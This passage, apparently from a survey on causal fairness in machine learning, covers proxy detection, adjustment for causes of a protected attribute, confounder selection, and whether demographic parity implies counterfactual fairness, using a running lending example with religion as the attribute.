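| Adult | gender | weekly hours, occupation, age, education | 0.03 | 0.01 | 125 | 23 |

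Using every feature gave the most accurate classifiers and the largest gaps in error rates between groups. The selected features kept the gaps small with little loss of accuracy, and did better than features chosen by first learning a causal graph. But there is no true graph to check these results against, and conditional mutual information measures the same kind of dependence that the selection was designed to remove. The results also depend heavily on what counts as admissible. On Adult, a prediction of income can reflect any effect of gender on occupation, hours or education and still score well.

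Group testing also reduced false alarms. With 1,000 simulated records and 1,000 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 features that were independent of A, while GrpSel dropped fewer than 5. But group testing does not solve the XOR problem. X₁ and X₂ fail when tested together, so GrpSel splits the pair, then keeps both features because each passes alone. Galhotra and colleagues rely on the composition axiom, which says that if A is independent of two variables separately, it is independent of them jointly. The axiom follows from faithfulness but fails for XOR. A final joint test of all the selected features would reveal the problem.

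Later methods use the same basic idea. *Fair Causal Feature Selection* (2023) looks for features independent of A within the Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set of variables that makes all others irrelevant to predicting Y. It reports comparable accuracy and better fairness on seven datasets, but notes that its tests may be inadequate for small samples. *Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (2024) handles features that arrive one at a time. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) discusses Galhotra and colleagues' work alongside methods that start from a partly known graph. Chikahara reduces the number of tests by grouping variables into clusters.

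### When nobody recorded the attribute

All of these tests need a column for A, which many institutions lack for legal reasons. In *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021), the same four researchers proposed instead using individual decisions that auditors or customers flag because they suspect bias. In one example, a manager notices that a résumé-screening program has ranked a well-qualified candidate named Latanya Sweeney too low. Neither the manager nor the program has a record of her race or gender, but her name suggests both.

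The method assumes that the flagged people all have the same value of A. If A directly affects two features and neither affects the other, they are dependent in the full data whichever recorded features the analyst holds fixed, because A is their hidden common cause. Among the flagged people, A does not vary, so it no longer makes the two features dependent. The method therefore labels two features as proxies if they are dependent in the full data whichever other recorded features are held fixed, but independent among the flagged people given some other features.

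If the manager looks at both a name and a postcode before flagging a case, the flag is a collider between them, and they become dependent among flagged cases even if they are independent overall. The method can therefore identify a pair of proxies only if the flaggers ignored at least one of them. To classify the rest, it combines the results for all pairs into a set of constraints and solves them. In graphs with few links per feature, the number of tests is proportional to n².

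On the MEPS, German and Adult data, predictions made without the proxies were about as accurate as those made with every feature, and their error-rate gaps were close to those of predictions made with only admissible features. The method found 95% of the proxies identified by causal graphs from earlier work on German and Adult. In simulated graphs, it found all the proxies when each pair of features had a 20% chance of a link, but only 83% when the chance was 50% or more. Its results were stable only with more than 25 flagged cases.

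In these experiments, the researchers simulated complaints by drawing the flagged cases at random from members of the disadvantaged group who had received negative outcomes, so everyone flagged had the same value of A. Real complaints would come from several groups, and some would be mistaken.

Removing the proxies is also not enough if they affect other inputs. Suppose religion affects years of borrowing, which affects an applicant's credit limit. The method defines a proxy as a feature that the protected attribute affects directly, so it would remove years of borrowing but could keep the credit limit. The score would then still depend on religion through the credit limit. The paper's lemma requires that intervening on the proxies not change the prediction, which is a stronger condition than leaving them out of the formula. A lender could meet this condition by treating the proxies as protected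 attributes too and testing the remaining features against them.

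## Can affected inputs be corrected when the attribute's causes are observed?

A lender that uses only inputs unaffected by religion, the protected attribute, must leave out years of borrowing, which may be its best predictor of repayment. It can keep that column if it can estimate how much religion changes it and remove that change. The estimate is easy when the attribute has no causes. When the attribute does have causes, the lender needs data on them and some knowledge of which columns record them.

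### An attribute with no causes

X(a) denotes the features a person would have if A took the value a. Ignorability means that, for every a, X(a) is independent of the person's actual A. A randomised drug trial guarantees this because a coin flip decides who gets the drug. The patients who got it and those who didn't would therefore have responded alike, on average, to either treatment.

Two common modelling assumptions are that a protected attribute A shares no cause with any other variable, and that the background terms are independent of one another. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out that these assumptions make A independent of X(a), because A depends only on its own background term and X(a) depends only on the others.

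Suppose the lender computes R from A and X, and let R(a) be the score a person would get with attribute a. Under ignorability,

P(R = r | do(A = a)) = P(R(a) = r) = P(R(a) = r | A = a) = P(R = r | A = a)

The middle step uses ignorability. The last step holds because people with A = a already have the score R(a). Interventional fairness requires the left-hand side to be the same for every a, and demographic parity requires this of the right-hand side, so the two are equivalent for an attribute with no causes. The lender therefore needs no causal graph and can use any method that enforces demographic parity, such as replacing each score with its percentile rank within the applicant's group.

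Ignorability is a strong assumption. Fawkes and colleagues accept it as an approximation for sex at birth across a country's whole population, but not for a selected group such as law school applicants. They reject it for race because, in the United States and many other countries, the race a child is born into is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, which affect almost everything measured about the child later. Yet almost all the models they found in the literature on counterfactual fairness assume ignorability, explicitly or implicitly. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to such a model satisfies demographic parity in the data behind the model. They argue that if ignorability is false, the causal modelling has achieved only demographic parity.

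### Comparing people who share the causes

Religion has causes, and place of origin is one of them. Let A = 0 stand for the religion that discourages loans and Z = 0 for the region with few banks. Half the applicants come from each region. The chance of belonging to religion 1 is 0.8 in the region with banks and 0.2 in the other. Years of borrowing, counted from some baseline, are

X = A + 2Z + noise

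where the noise averages zero and is unrelated to A and Z.

Members of religion 1 have borrowed for 2.6 years on average, compared with 0.4 years for members of religion 0. Religion causes only 1 year of this 2.2-year gap. The other 1.2 years arise because 80% of religion 1's members come from the region with banks, compared with 20% of religion 0's, and coming from that region adds 2 years of borrowing.

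To isolate religion's part, the lender can compare people from the same region. If ignorability holds within each region, the argument for an attribute with no causes applies to each region separately, and averaging over regions gives the adjustment formula:

P(R = r | do(A = a)) = Σ_z P(R = r | A = a, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The conditional distribution P(R = r | A = a) averages the same terms, but with weights P(Z = z | A = a), so it reflects where members of each religion come from. The adjustment formula gives both religions the same mix of regions. In the example, the average of X would be (1 + 3)/2 = 2 if everyone belonged to religion 1 and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 if everyone belonged to religion 0. The difference is 1, which is the correct value.

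The lender could now subtract either of two numbers from the borrowing records of people of religion 1. The table shows the average score for each combination of region and religion.

| Region | Religion | Share of applicants | X | X − 2.2A | X − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | A = 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z = 0 | A = 1 | 10% | 1 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Z = 1 | A = 0 | 10% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z = 1 | A = 1 | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |

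Subtracting 2.2A gives both religions an average of 0.4, though their distributions still have different shapes. But within each region, members of religion 1 now score 1.2 lower than members of religion 0, so changing someone's religion from 0 to 1 would lower their score by 1.2. The lender has penalised members of religion 1 because most of them come from a region with banks.

Subtracting 1A removes the effect of religion, so neighbours of different religions then have the same average score. The religious groups still differ by 1.2 overall because the score also depends on where people come from. If the lender used a linear regression of X on A alone, the coefficient on A would be 2.2 and the correction would be too large. A regression on both A and Z gives coefficients of 1 and 2, and the lender subtracts only the A term.

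### Why the direct causes are enough

The formula needs ignorability within levels of Z. This holds if Z contains all the direct causes of A, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. In the structural equation A = f(Z, V), only the background term V makes A vary among people with the same Z. R(a) does not depend on V, because setting A to a replaces the only equation in which V appears. If V is also independent of all the other background terms, then A and R(a) are independent among people with the same Z, as if religion were assigned at random within each region.

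The proof does not restrict how the features affect one another or how the lender combines them, so one list of direct causes works for every score the lender might build. But the list must include every direct cause that A shares with the features, because an unrecorded one would become part of V, and V would no longer be independent of the rest.

Several causal fairness papers build this idea into a template called the standard fairness model. It sorts the variables into the attribute, the outcome, the mediators between them and the observed confounders, which create a non-causal association between attribute and outcome. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies the template to a score that predicts reoffending, with race as the attribute, birthplace as the confounder and prior criminal records as the mediator. The analyst must put each column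 in the right group but doesn't need to draw the arrows inside a group. In the version in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), the confounders don't have to cause the attribute. An unrecorded variable may affect both the confounders and the attribute, provided that adjusting for the confounders still blocks every non-causal path between the attribute and the outcome.

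### Correcting a whole score

A score that is independent of A given Z is interventionally fair. This condition is stricter than necessary, because it also rules out scores on which religion's effects in the two regions cancel out.

The lender can achieve that independence without assuming a linear model. It can take any score, find each applicant's percentile among people of the same religion and region, and replace the applicant's score with the score at that percentile among everyone from that region. If the original score is continuous, the adjusted score has the same distribution for both religions within each region. Like any independence condition, this guarantees nothing about individual applicants.

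Using percentiles requires many people in every combination of A and Z. Another option is to build the correction into training. Chikahara minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times a penalty for how far apart the distributions P(R | do(A = a)) are for different values of a. The method estimates these distributions by inverse probability weighting, in which each person counts 1/P(A = a | Z = z) times. Among 1,000 applicants in the running example, 500 belong to religion 1. Of these, the 100 from the region with few banks count 5 times each, and the 400 from the other region count 1.25 times each. Each region then has a total weight of 500, and the weighted average of X is 2, the same as with the adjustment formula.

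Chikahara tested the approach on the Adult, German and OULAD (student records) datasets without giving the method the causes of A. The method used a graph estimated from the data to list candidate adjustment sets, and penalised the largest gap that any of them produced. The table gives each model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), followed by the remaining gap between the interventional distributions.

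| Data | All features, no correction | Chikahara's correction | Only features A does not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.874, gap 0.030 | 0.829, gap 0.014 | 0.709, gap 0 |
| German | 0.762, gap 0.173 | 0.760, gap 0.065 | 0.582, gap 0 |
| OULAD | 0.697, gap 0.061 | 0.660, gap 0.001 | 0.628, gap 0 |

Correcting affected inputs preserved much more accuracy than dropping them, especially on the German data, where the model limited to unaffected features did little better than chance. However, correction did not remove the whole gap. Raising λ shrinks the gap but also lowers accuracy, so the lender has to decide how much of the effect it will tolerate. Chikahara measured the gaps using graphs from earlier work, so the zeros in the last column are only as reliable as those graphs.

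### When the group average is the right thing to subtract

Subtracting each religion's average from X failed in the running example, but Kilbertus and colleagues worked out the conditions under which it works. They state their results for proxies such as names because they think intervening on a name is easier to make sense of than intervening on race or gender. But the proofs don't depend on anything specific to proxies, so A can take the proxy's place.

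Their Theorem 2 assumes that the attribute's influence on X is additive and linear, so that X = g + μA, where g collects everything else that matters to X. Then any predictor of the form

R = r(X − E[X | do(A)])

is free of A's effect, for any function r. To see why, note that E[X | do(A)] is μA plus a constant. Subtracting it from X cancels μA and leaves g minus the constant, which does not contain A.

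The theorem uses the average of X under an intervention on A, which the lender's records don't directly contain. Corollary 1 allows the ordinary group average, E[X | A], to be used instead if every directed path from an ancestor of A to X passes through A. This condition always holds when A has no ancestors. It fails in the lender's case because place of origin (Z) affects borrowing (X) directly, as well as through religion (A). The group average is therefore 0.4 + 2.2A, whereas the interventional average is 1 + A.

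Kilbertus and colleagues warn against using "regressed out features", X − E[X | A], without checking this condition. The warning matters most for proxies. For example, a person's ethnicity affects both their name and many other features, so regressing those features on the name alone attributes ethnicity's effects to the name. An institution that wants to remove the name's effect has to adjust for ethnicity, just as the lender adjusts for place of origin.

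The additivity assumption matters too. Suppose religion affects borrowing only where there are banks, so that X = 2AZ + noise. The average effect over both regions is still 1, so the lender subtracts A. Changing someone's religion from 0 to 1 then raises their score by 1 in the region with banks and lowers it by 1 in the other. The average score is the same under either intervention, but the scores are more spread out when everyone belongs to religion 1, so the distributions differ. Kilbertus and colleagues call equality of the average scores "no proxy discrimination in expectation", and they prove that it holds without additivity as long as r is linear. The lender can do better in this example by estimating the effect separately in each region and subtracting 2AZ.

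### Choosing Z without the graph

All of this assumes that the lender knows which columns to put in Z. If it cannot list the direct causes of religion, or has not recorded all of them, a different set may still work. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2011), in *A new criterion for confounder selection*, proposed asking two questions about every column that precedes the attribute, or in their medical setting the treatment:

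- Is it a cause of the treatment?
- Is it a cause of the outcome?

Under the disjunctive cause criterion, the analyst adjusts for every recorded column that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. For the lender, the treatment is religion and the outcome is years of borrowing, the feature it wants to correct. VanderWeele and Shpitser proved that if any subset of the recorded columns is an adjustment set, the subset chosen by this rule is one too. The analyst doesn't have to know how the columns affect one another. Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022) add in *Confounder Selection* that the result requires faithfulness.

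Adjusting for causes of either religion or borrowing, rather than only causes of both, can matter when a common cause is unrecorded. Suppose the lender never recorded place of origin but did record how far each applicant lived from a bank as a child, and that place of origin affects borrowing only through this distance. Distance doesn't cause religion, so a lender that adjusts only for common causes would have nothing to adjust for. The disjunctive rule includes distance because it affects borrowing, and holding it fixed closes the only non-causal path between religion and borrowing. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, uses a graph of this form to argue that the common-cause rule is too conservative.

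Adjusting for every earlier column makes the opposite mistake, because some of those columns may be colliders. Suppose half of all parents are devout and half are wealthy, independently, and the lender has recorded neither trait. Children of devout parents belong to religion 1 with probability 0.8, and other children with probability 0.2. Children of wealthy parents later borrow for 2 years longer, and belonging to religion 1 adds 1 year. Parents who are devout, wealthy or both send their children to a private religious school, which affects neither religion nor borrowing.

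Without adjustment, the gap between the religions is 1 year, which equals the effect of religion. Among former pupils of the school, however, those without devout parents must have wealthy ones, so members of religion 0 are more likely to come from wealthy families than members of religion 1. The gap among former pupils is only 0.44 years. Among everyone else it is 1 year, and since three quarters of people attended the school, the adjustment formula gives 0.58. A lender that subtracted 0.58A would leave 0.42 years of religion's effect in the score. The disjunctive rule avoids this error because the school is a cause of neither religion nor borrowing.

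Using the school as an input to the score creates a further problem. The school is then a cause of the score, and parents' devoutness connects the school to religion. Holding the school fixed would close that path but reopen the path through wealth, so no set of recorded columns is an adjustment set for the whole score. The lender can instead correct X first, without adjustment, and then compute the score from X − A and the school, neither of which religion affects.

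Statisticians disagree about how often colliders matter in practice. Guo and colleagues trace the case for adjusting for everything to the idea that an observational study should imitate a randomised trial, which balances every earlier variable. Donald Rubin defended this position against counterexamples such as the school example, and could not think of a credible real situation in which he would leave a true covariate unbalanced. Kennedy and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Discussion of "Data-driven confounder selection via Markov and Bayesian networks"*, suggest a compromise for analysts who cannot tell which columns are colliders. If at most one column is a collider, the analyst can estimate the effect with all the columns, then again leaving out each one in turn. One of the estimates must be right, so the true effect lies between the smallest and the largest. In the school example the range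 is 0.58 to 1, so a lender that subtracted 0.79A, using the midpoint, would have a coefficient wrong by at most 0.21.

The disjunctive rule is guaranteed to work only if some subset of the recorded columns is an adjustment set. The lender cannot check this condition because, as Guo and colleagues note, observational data alone cannot test ignorability given Z. If the condition fails, the rule can produce a larger bias than adjusting for every recorded column.

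### Keeping effects of the attribute out of Z

A lender that holds current neighbourhood fixed can miss religion's effect on borrowing, and can therefore correct for it wrongly. Suppose 0.6 of religion's 1-year effect comes through neighbourhood. Adding neighbourhood to Z lowers the estimate to 0.4, provided nothing unrecorded affects both neighbourhood and borrowing. Subtracting 0.4A then leaves 0.6 of the effect in the score. Variables affected by mediators are also unsafe to include in Z. Fawkes and Evans give the general rule that an adjustment set contains no descendants of any variable on a directed path from the attribute to the outcome.

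The date a variable refers to often shows whether adjusting for it is safe. In VanderWeele's example, body mass index and exercise may each affect the other, so if a study measures both at the same visit, it is unclear whether to adjust for body mass index. Using body mass index from a year earlier largely settles the question. By the same reasoning, the lender should use applicants' childhood addresses rather than their current ones.

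### When the causes nearly determine the attribute

The adjustment formula relies on positivity, because it compares people who have the same Z but different A. If everyone from the region with banks belongs to religion 1 and everyone from the other region to religion 0, then A = Z for every applicant, and X = A + 2Z + noise produces the same records as X = 3A + noise or X = 3Z + noise. The effect of religion could be 1, 3 or 0 years, and more records from the same regions would not show which.

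The independence condition also becomes useless for checking a lender's score. Each region has only one religion, so every score is independent of A given Z, even one based on nothing but religion.

Near-violations are more common and cause a milder form of the same problem. If 99% of people in each region belong to the local majority religion, instead of 80%, the standard error of the estimated effect is about four times as large, and the lender needs about sixteen times as many records to compensate. Inverse probability weighting then counts each member of a local minority 100 times, so a few unusual people can determine the result. Chikahara tries capping such weights. With 1,000 applicants from each region and a cap of 10, the ten minority members in a region count as 100 people instead of 1,000. Capping makes the estimate more stable, but it no longer estimates P(R | do(A = a)), because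 the two weighted religious groups no longer have the same mix of regions.

A regression produces an estimate even when some combinations of A and Z have no data, unless A and Z coincide completely. If one region contains both religions and the other only one, a linear model applies the effect estimated in the mixed region to both. This would be badly wrong in the example where religion affected borrowing only in the region with banks.

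Race is a hard case because parents' race directly causes a child's race and also affects the child's later circumstances through the family's wealth, education and neighbourhood. Holding parents' race fixed leaves very little variation in the child's race to compare. Kusner and colleagues mention adding parents' race to the graph as another protected attribute. Fawkes and colleagues reply that parents' race is correlated with the same family circumstances one generation earlier, so ignorability fails for the parents too.

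A lender could instead adjust for family wealth, education and neighbourhood at the time of birth. If parents' race affects an applicant's finances only through these three variables and the applicant's own race, holding the three fixed closes the paths through parents' race. People of different races do share values of these variables, and adjusting for parents' race as well would lose that overlap (positivity) without closing any further paths. Parents' race then resembles an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. VanderWeele recommends leaving known instruments out of the adjustment, as does *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* (2025), because including them can amplify the bias from any hidden common cause. But he also warns that analysts rarely know enough to be sure that a variable is an instrument. To be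 sure of this, the lender would have to know every route by which parents' race affects a person's finances and have data on each one.

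## Does removing the effect on groups also remove it for each individual?

A lender that has recorded all the causes of religion can make its scores interventionally fair, but changing an applicant's religion could still raise or lower their score, as long as the gains and losses balance across applicants. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which women face educational barriers, and a university can satisfy demographic parity by admitting only the women who faced few of them.

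Suppose all applicants come from one region and ignorability holds among them, so that we can set aside the causes of religion. Interventional fairness is then the same as demographic parity. The only remaining question is whether parity also ensures counterfactual fairness, and researchers have given opposite answers.

### The case for equivalence

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two definitions are nearly interchangeable. Both of their theorems assume that the background terms, which they call latent variables, are independent of the protected attribute.

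Their Theorem 5 states that a counterfactually fair score satisfies demographic parity. Averaging the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone of religion a gives

P(R(a) = r | A = a) = P(R(a′) = r | A = a)

The left-hand side is the actual distribution of scores in religion a. The background terms are independent of A, so the right-hand side equals P(R(a′) = r | A = a′), the actual distribution of scores in religion a′. The two distributions are therefore equal.

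Theorem 4 goes the other way. It states that anyone can turn a score that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one by a trivial modification:

1. Start with a score R′(x, a) that satisfies demographic parity.
2. Treat that score as the applicant's latent variable, u = R′(x, a). Parity makes u independent of A, as the assumption requires.
3. Define the new score as R = u. This formula does not contain A, so changing A while holding u fixed leaves the score unchanged.

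Every applicant's new score equals the old one. The proof works because the analyst can choose the causal model, as Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge. They contrast this with earlier work by Nilforoshan and colleagues, who showed that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is already fixed.

They also argue on practical grounds for correcting predictions by percentile within each race and sex group. On the law school data, this method's typical error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for a predictor built on an inferred latent variable for knowledge and 0.881 for an unconstrained regression. The percentile method is also much simpler and keeps the order of students within each group, which the causal methods changed.

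Silva replied in 2024 that the order is a poor benchmark because the law school inputs predict grades only weakly, so any two predictors that use different information will rank students differently. Silva's main objection is to the theorems. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still repeats the claimed equivalence as an established result.

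### When counterfactual fairness implies independence

Silva accepts Theorem 5 only in the special case where the score depends only on background terms that are independent of A. This excludes a score based on place of origin, which is counterfactually fair but violates parity. Versions of counterfactual fairness that exempt some pathways have no simple connection to parity either. For image classifiers, *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) likewise makes the implication from counterfactual fairness to group fairness depend on whether another attribute is present.

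Fawkes and Evans prove a version that also covers attributes with observed causes. If a score computed from the records is counterfactually fair and Z is an adjustment set, then R is independent of A given Z. The proof compares the scores of people with the same Z:

1. The actual scores of people with religion a′ are their scores R(a′).
2. Holding Z fixed makes religion as good as random, so people with religion a would have the same distribution of R(a′).
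3. Counterfactual fairness means that replacing R(a′) with R(a) does not change the distribution for people with religion a.
4. R(a) is the actual score of people with religion a.

The score based on place of origin satisfies this condition because everyone from the same region gets the same score. The lender can also use the result to rule out counterfactual fairness, but not to confirm it. If region is an adjustment set and a score depends on religion among people from the same region, that score is not counterfactually fair.

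### A counterfactual score that no data can reveal

The converse fails even when A has no causes. Silva shows this with an example in which X(0) and X(1), the values of X a person would have under each value of A, are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The score standardises X within each religious group. If X(0) and X(1) both have mean 0 and variance 1, the score is R = X. It has the same distribution in both groups for every ρ, so it satisfies parity.

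Consider an applicant with A = 0 and X = 1.5, whose score is 1.5. If she had belonged to religion 1, her score would have been X(1). Given that X(0) = 1.5, X(1) is normal with mean 1.5ρ and variance 1 − ρ². Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 1:

| ρ | Mean of her counterfactual score | Variance | Chance that she would have been approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 100% |
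| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 39% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 16% |

In all three cases, the lender approves about 16% of people in each religion, and its records have the same distribution. The correlation would be 1 if how long people borrow depended on the same traits, in the same proportions, in both religions. It would be 0 if how long they borrow depended on income in one religion and on an unrelated trait, such as closeness to a particular congregation, in the other.

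More data would not show which value of X(0) goes with which value of X(1). Even an experiment that assigned religion at random would show only the two separate distributions, which the lender already has. Silva cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who called assumptions of this kind metaphysical because they have some implications that no experiment could falsify.

Fawkes and Evans show that even the looser definition of counterfactual fairness, which compares distributions, requires a correlation of 1 when the score is a fixed function of the recorded data. The applicant's record determines her actual score, so the actual distribution puts all its probability on 1.5. The counterfactual distribution must match it. For this score, the two distributions match for every applicant only if ρ = 1.

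According to Silva, Theorem 4 mistakenly treats a mathematical construct as a real latent variable. If ρ = 0, the value u = 1.5 correctly describes where the applicant stands within her own religion, but she would not have kept that value if she had belonged to the other religion. The model in the proof fits the data perfectly but still gives the wrong counterfactual. Rosenblatt and Witter show that *some* model consistent with the data makes a parity score counterfactually fair. A lender who wants to know how religion affects real applicants needs the score to be fair under the model that produced their records.

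### How many people could be affected

For a yes-or-no decision, the uncertainty can be as large as possible. Suppose the lender approves exactly half of each religion, so approval is independent of religion. Following an example from Fawkes and Evans, we can sort applicants into four types according to what would happen to them under each religion:

| Type | Share of applicants |
|---|---|
| Refused under either religion | λ |
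| Approved under either religion | λ |
| Approved only under religion 1 | ½ − λ |
| Approved only under religion 0 | ½ − λ |

Every λ from 0 to ½ gives an approval rate of one half in both religions, but the share of people whose result does not depend on religion is 2λ, which ranges from 0 to 1. Religion affects nobody's result at λ = ½, while at λ = 0 every applicant would have received the opposite decision under the other religion.

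This range narrows as approval rates move away from one half. If the lender approves 10% of each religion, religion can change the result for at most 20% of people. But at that maximum, the lender would refuse the other 80% under either religion, so every approved applicant would owe the approval to their religion.

One response is to report a range rather than a single number, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* does for the COMPAS reoffending score. Silva recommends more work of this kind.

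Another is to assume that the effect never goes in opposite directions for different people. If belonging to religion 1 never causes anyone to be denied, nobody is of the fourth type. The third and fourth types are equally common when the approval rates are equal, so nobody is of the third type either, and parity implies individual fairness. But a corrected score will often violate this assumption. If religion 1 adds between 0 and 2 years to people's borrowing and the lender subtracts the average effect of 1 year, the remaining effect is positive for some people and negative for others.

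### Why exact individual fairness is rare in discrete models

Only one value of λ in the table makes approval counterfactually fair. Fawkes and Evans generalise this to prove that fair scores use no descendants of A in almost all discrete models.

Each model can be described by the probabilities of its response types, like the four in the table. For any given score, counterfactual fairness is a polynomial equation in these probabilities. If the score uses a descendant of A, then in some model changing A switches that descendant between two values that give different scores, so the polynomial is not zero there. A polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere, so the score is unfair in almost all models. Because there are only finitely many functions of discrete features, almost all models make every score that uses a descendant of A unfair. If A affects every feature, then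 in almost all models only constant scores are counterfactually fair.

"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible models, but they can still occur. In one exception from the same paper, X = 2A + N, where N is 0 or 1. A score that depends only on whether X is even uses a descendant of A but does not change when A does. People can also design columns so that such exact relationships hold. The theorem does not cover continuous features.

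If the score R is independent of religion A given an adjustment set Z, then members of religion 0 with the same Z would have had the same distribution of scores under religion 1. Fawkes and Evans prove that the two conditions are equivalent. The guarantee does not extend to a narrower group, such as those members who have borrowed for ten years, because religion affects years of borrowing. For a group defined by an affected feature, the distribution of scores under religion 1 depends on how X(0) relates to X(1), which is unknown.

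### Assuming that people keep their rank

Additive noise is the simplest assumption that settles whether removing the effect on groups also removes it for each individual. Suppose a score is X = g(A) + U, where A is religion and U is noise. If each person's U would be the same whatever their religion, then X − g(A) is counterfactually fair. Silva notes that when X = A + U, any linear score in A and X that satisfies parity must be a function of X − A, so parity appears to ensure counterfactual fairness without any causal reasoning.

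The equation X = A + U contains a causal assumption that each person's background term U stays the same when A changes. If instead X = A + U(A), where each person has a different background term for each value of A, the data and the results of any experiment can be exactly the same. The score X − A still satisfies parity, but changing A changes an individual's score.

Rank preservation is a more flexible assumption because it allows the two groups to have distributions of different shapes. In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019), a woman with more education than 60% of women would have had more education than 60% of men if she had been a man. Their method uses a causal graph in which the protected attribute has no causes, and adjusts the features it affects in causal order:

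1. Find the woman's education percentile among women, and give her the education level at that percentile among men.
2. Find her salary percentile among women with her actual education, and give her the salary at that percentile among men with her adjusted education.

The lender can train any model on the adjusted data. If people keep their ranks, the resulting score is counterfactually fair. If they don't, Plečko and Meinshausen prove that the guarantee still holds for groups but not for individuals. In both cases, the graph and the estimated distributions must be correct.

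A parity score can be unfair to individuals even if their ranks would be the same in either group, because it can treat equal ranks differently. Suppose ρ = 1 in Silva's example, but the lender uses R = X for religion 0 and R = −X for religion 1. Both religions have the same bell-shaped distribution of scores, but an applicant who scores 1.5 would have scored −1.5 in the other religion. Rosenblatt and Witter's percentile method avoids this problem by keeping the order within each group. It gives individuals the same score under either religion if their ranks on the original score would stay the same.

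Discrete features cause a further problem because many people share a rank. If 70% of women and 60% of men have no degree, the method leaves women with degrees unchanged, but some women without degrees must receive one in the adjusted data. Plečko and Meinshausen choose them at random, giving each a one-in-seven chance. Two women with identical records can therefore get different adjusted records and different scores.

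### Matching people on several features

With several features, "keeping one's rank" can mean different things, and the two-step method uses the causal graph to choose among them. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) proposes replacing the graph with a matching between the two groups' distributions, which gives each person a counterpart in the other group, or several counterparts with different probabilities. A score is fair under a given matching if it is the same for each person and their counterparts.

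Of the many possible matchings, optimal transport chooses the one that minimises the average squared distance between people and their counterparts. This is the same as matching ranks when there is one continuous feature, and it accounts for the features' joint distribution when there are several. In data on the bodies of 247 men and 260 women, the method matched a man of 190 cm and 80 kg to a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. On the law school data, a linear causal model gave some students counterfactual grade averages above the maximum of 4.0, whereas optimal transport kept counterparts within the range of the data.

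De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport finds the true counterfactuals under these conditions:

- A has no causes among the features and shares no hidden causes with them.
- A person's features and A together determine the background terms.
- The features have continuous distributions with finite variances.
- The true map from a person to their counterfactual is the gradient of a convex function, which is the many-feature analogue of an increasing function.

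Linear models with additive noise satisfy the last condition because changing A shifts everyone by the same amount. A simple nonlinear model does not:

X₁ = U₁

X₂ = A·X₁² + U₂

Changing A from 0 to 1 should leave X₁ unchanged and add X₁² to X₂. This map is not a gradient, because a gradient's cross-derivatives must be equal, and here X₂'s new value depends on X₁ while X₁'s new value does not depend on X₂. If U₁ and U₂ are independent normal variables, optimal transport must change X₁ for some people even though A has no effect on it. The lender could not detect the error by comparing distributions, because the matched distributions would be correct.

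Practitioners can also abuse the freedom to choose a matching. De Lara and colleagues prove that any classifier satisfying parity is counterfactually fair under at least one matching. If a lender approves 30% of applicants from each religion, it can match approved applicants with approved applicants and refused with refused, then report that everyone gets the same decision as their counterpart. This result is close to Rosenblatt and Witter's Theorem 4, but De Lara and colleagues present it as a warning about "fair-washing" and argue that practitioners must be able to justify their choice of counterparts.

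### Using counterparts in a score

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, assume that the background terms are independent of A and that X and A together determine them, so each person has exactly one counterfactual record. If the counterfactual records are correct, the most accurate fair score is the average of the ordinary predictions for the actual and counterfactual records, weighted by the sizes of the groups. If the religions are equally common and the two predictions are 0.9 and 0.7, the applicant gets 0.8 under either religion.

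They also limit the error caused by imperfect counterparts. If every estimated counterpart is within a distance ε of the true one, and the ordinary prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance, then changing A changes the fair score by at most Lε on average. A lender can calculate L from its own formula but cannot measure ε without knowing the true counterparts, so the bound still requires an untestable assumption about the size of ε.

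*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to variation that the latent variable does not explain. In its example, a student's features depend on gender, ability (the latent variable) and luck, such as having a distracting neighbour while doing homework. The paper assumes that ability is independent of gender and that a known formula recovers it from the records. Its counterfactual keeps a student's ability but draws her luck again. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among students of equal ability, which is a stronger condition than parity overall.

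Drawing luck again also weakens the protection for individuals. Under the definition, a student's score could change if her gender changed, as long as the distribution of scores for students of her ability stayed the same. The definition therefore protects groups defined by ability, and only if the formula for ability is right.

### When the assumptions are plausible

The additive noise assumption can be partly tested. If A has no causes, the distributions of X in the two groups can differ only by a shift, so the residuals must be independent of A. The law school data fail this test. When Rosenblatt and Witter rebuilt the residual method that Kusner and colleagues had used, the admission test residuals still differed across race and sex groups (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). Passing the test would not confirm the assumption, since U(A) can have the same distribution for every value of A.

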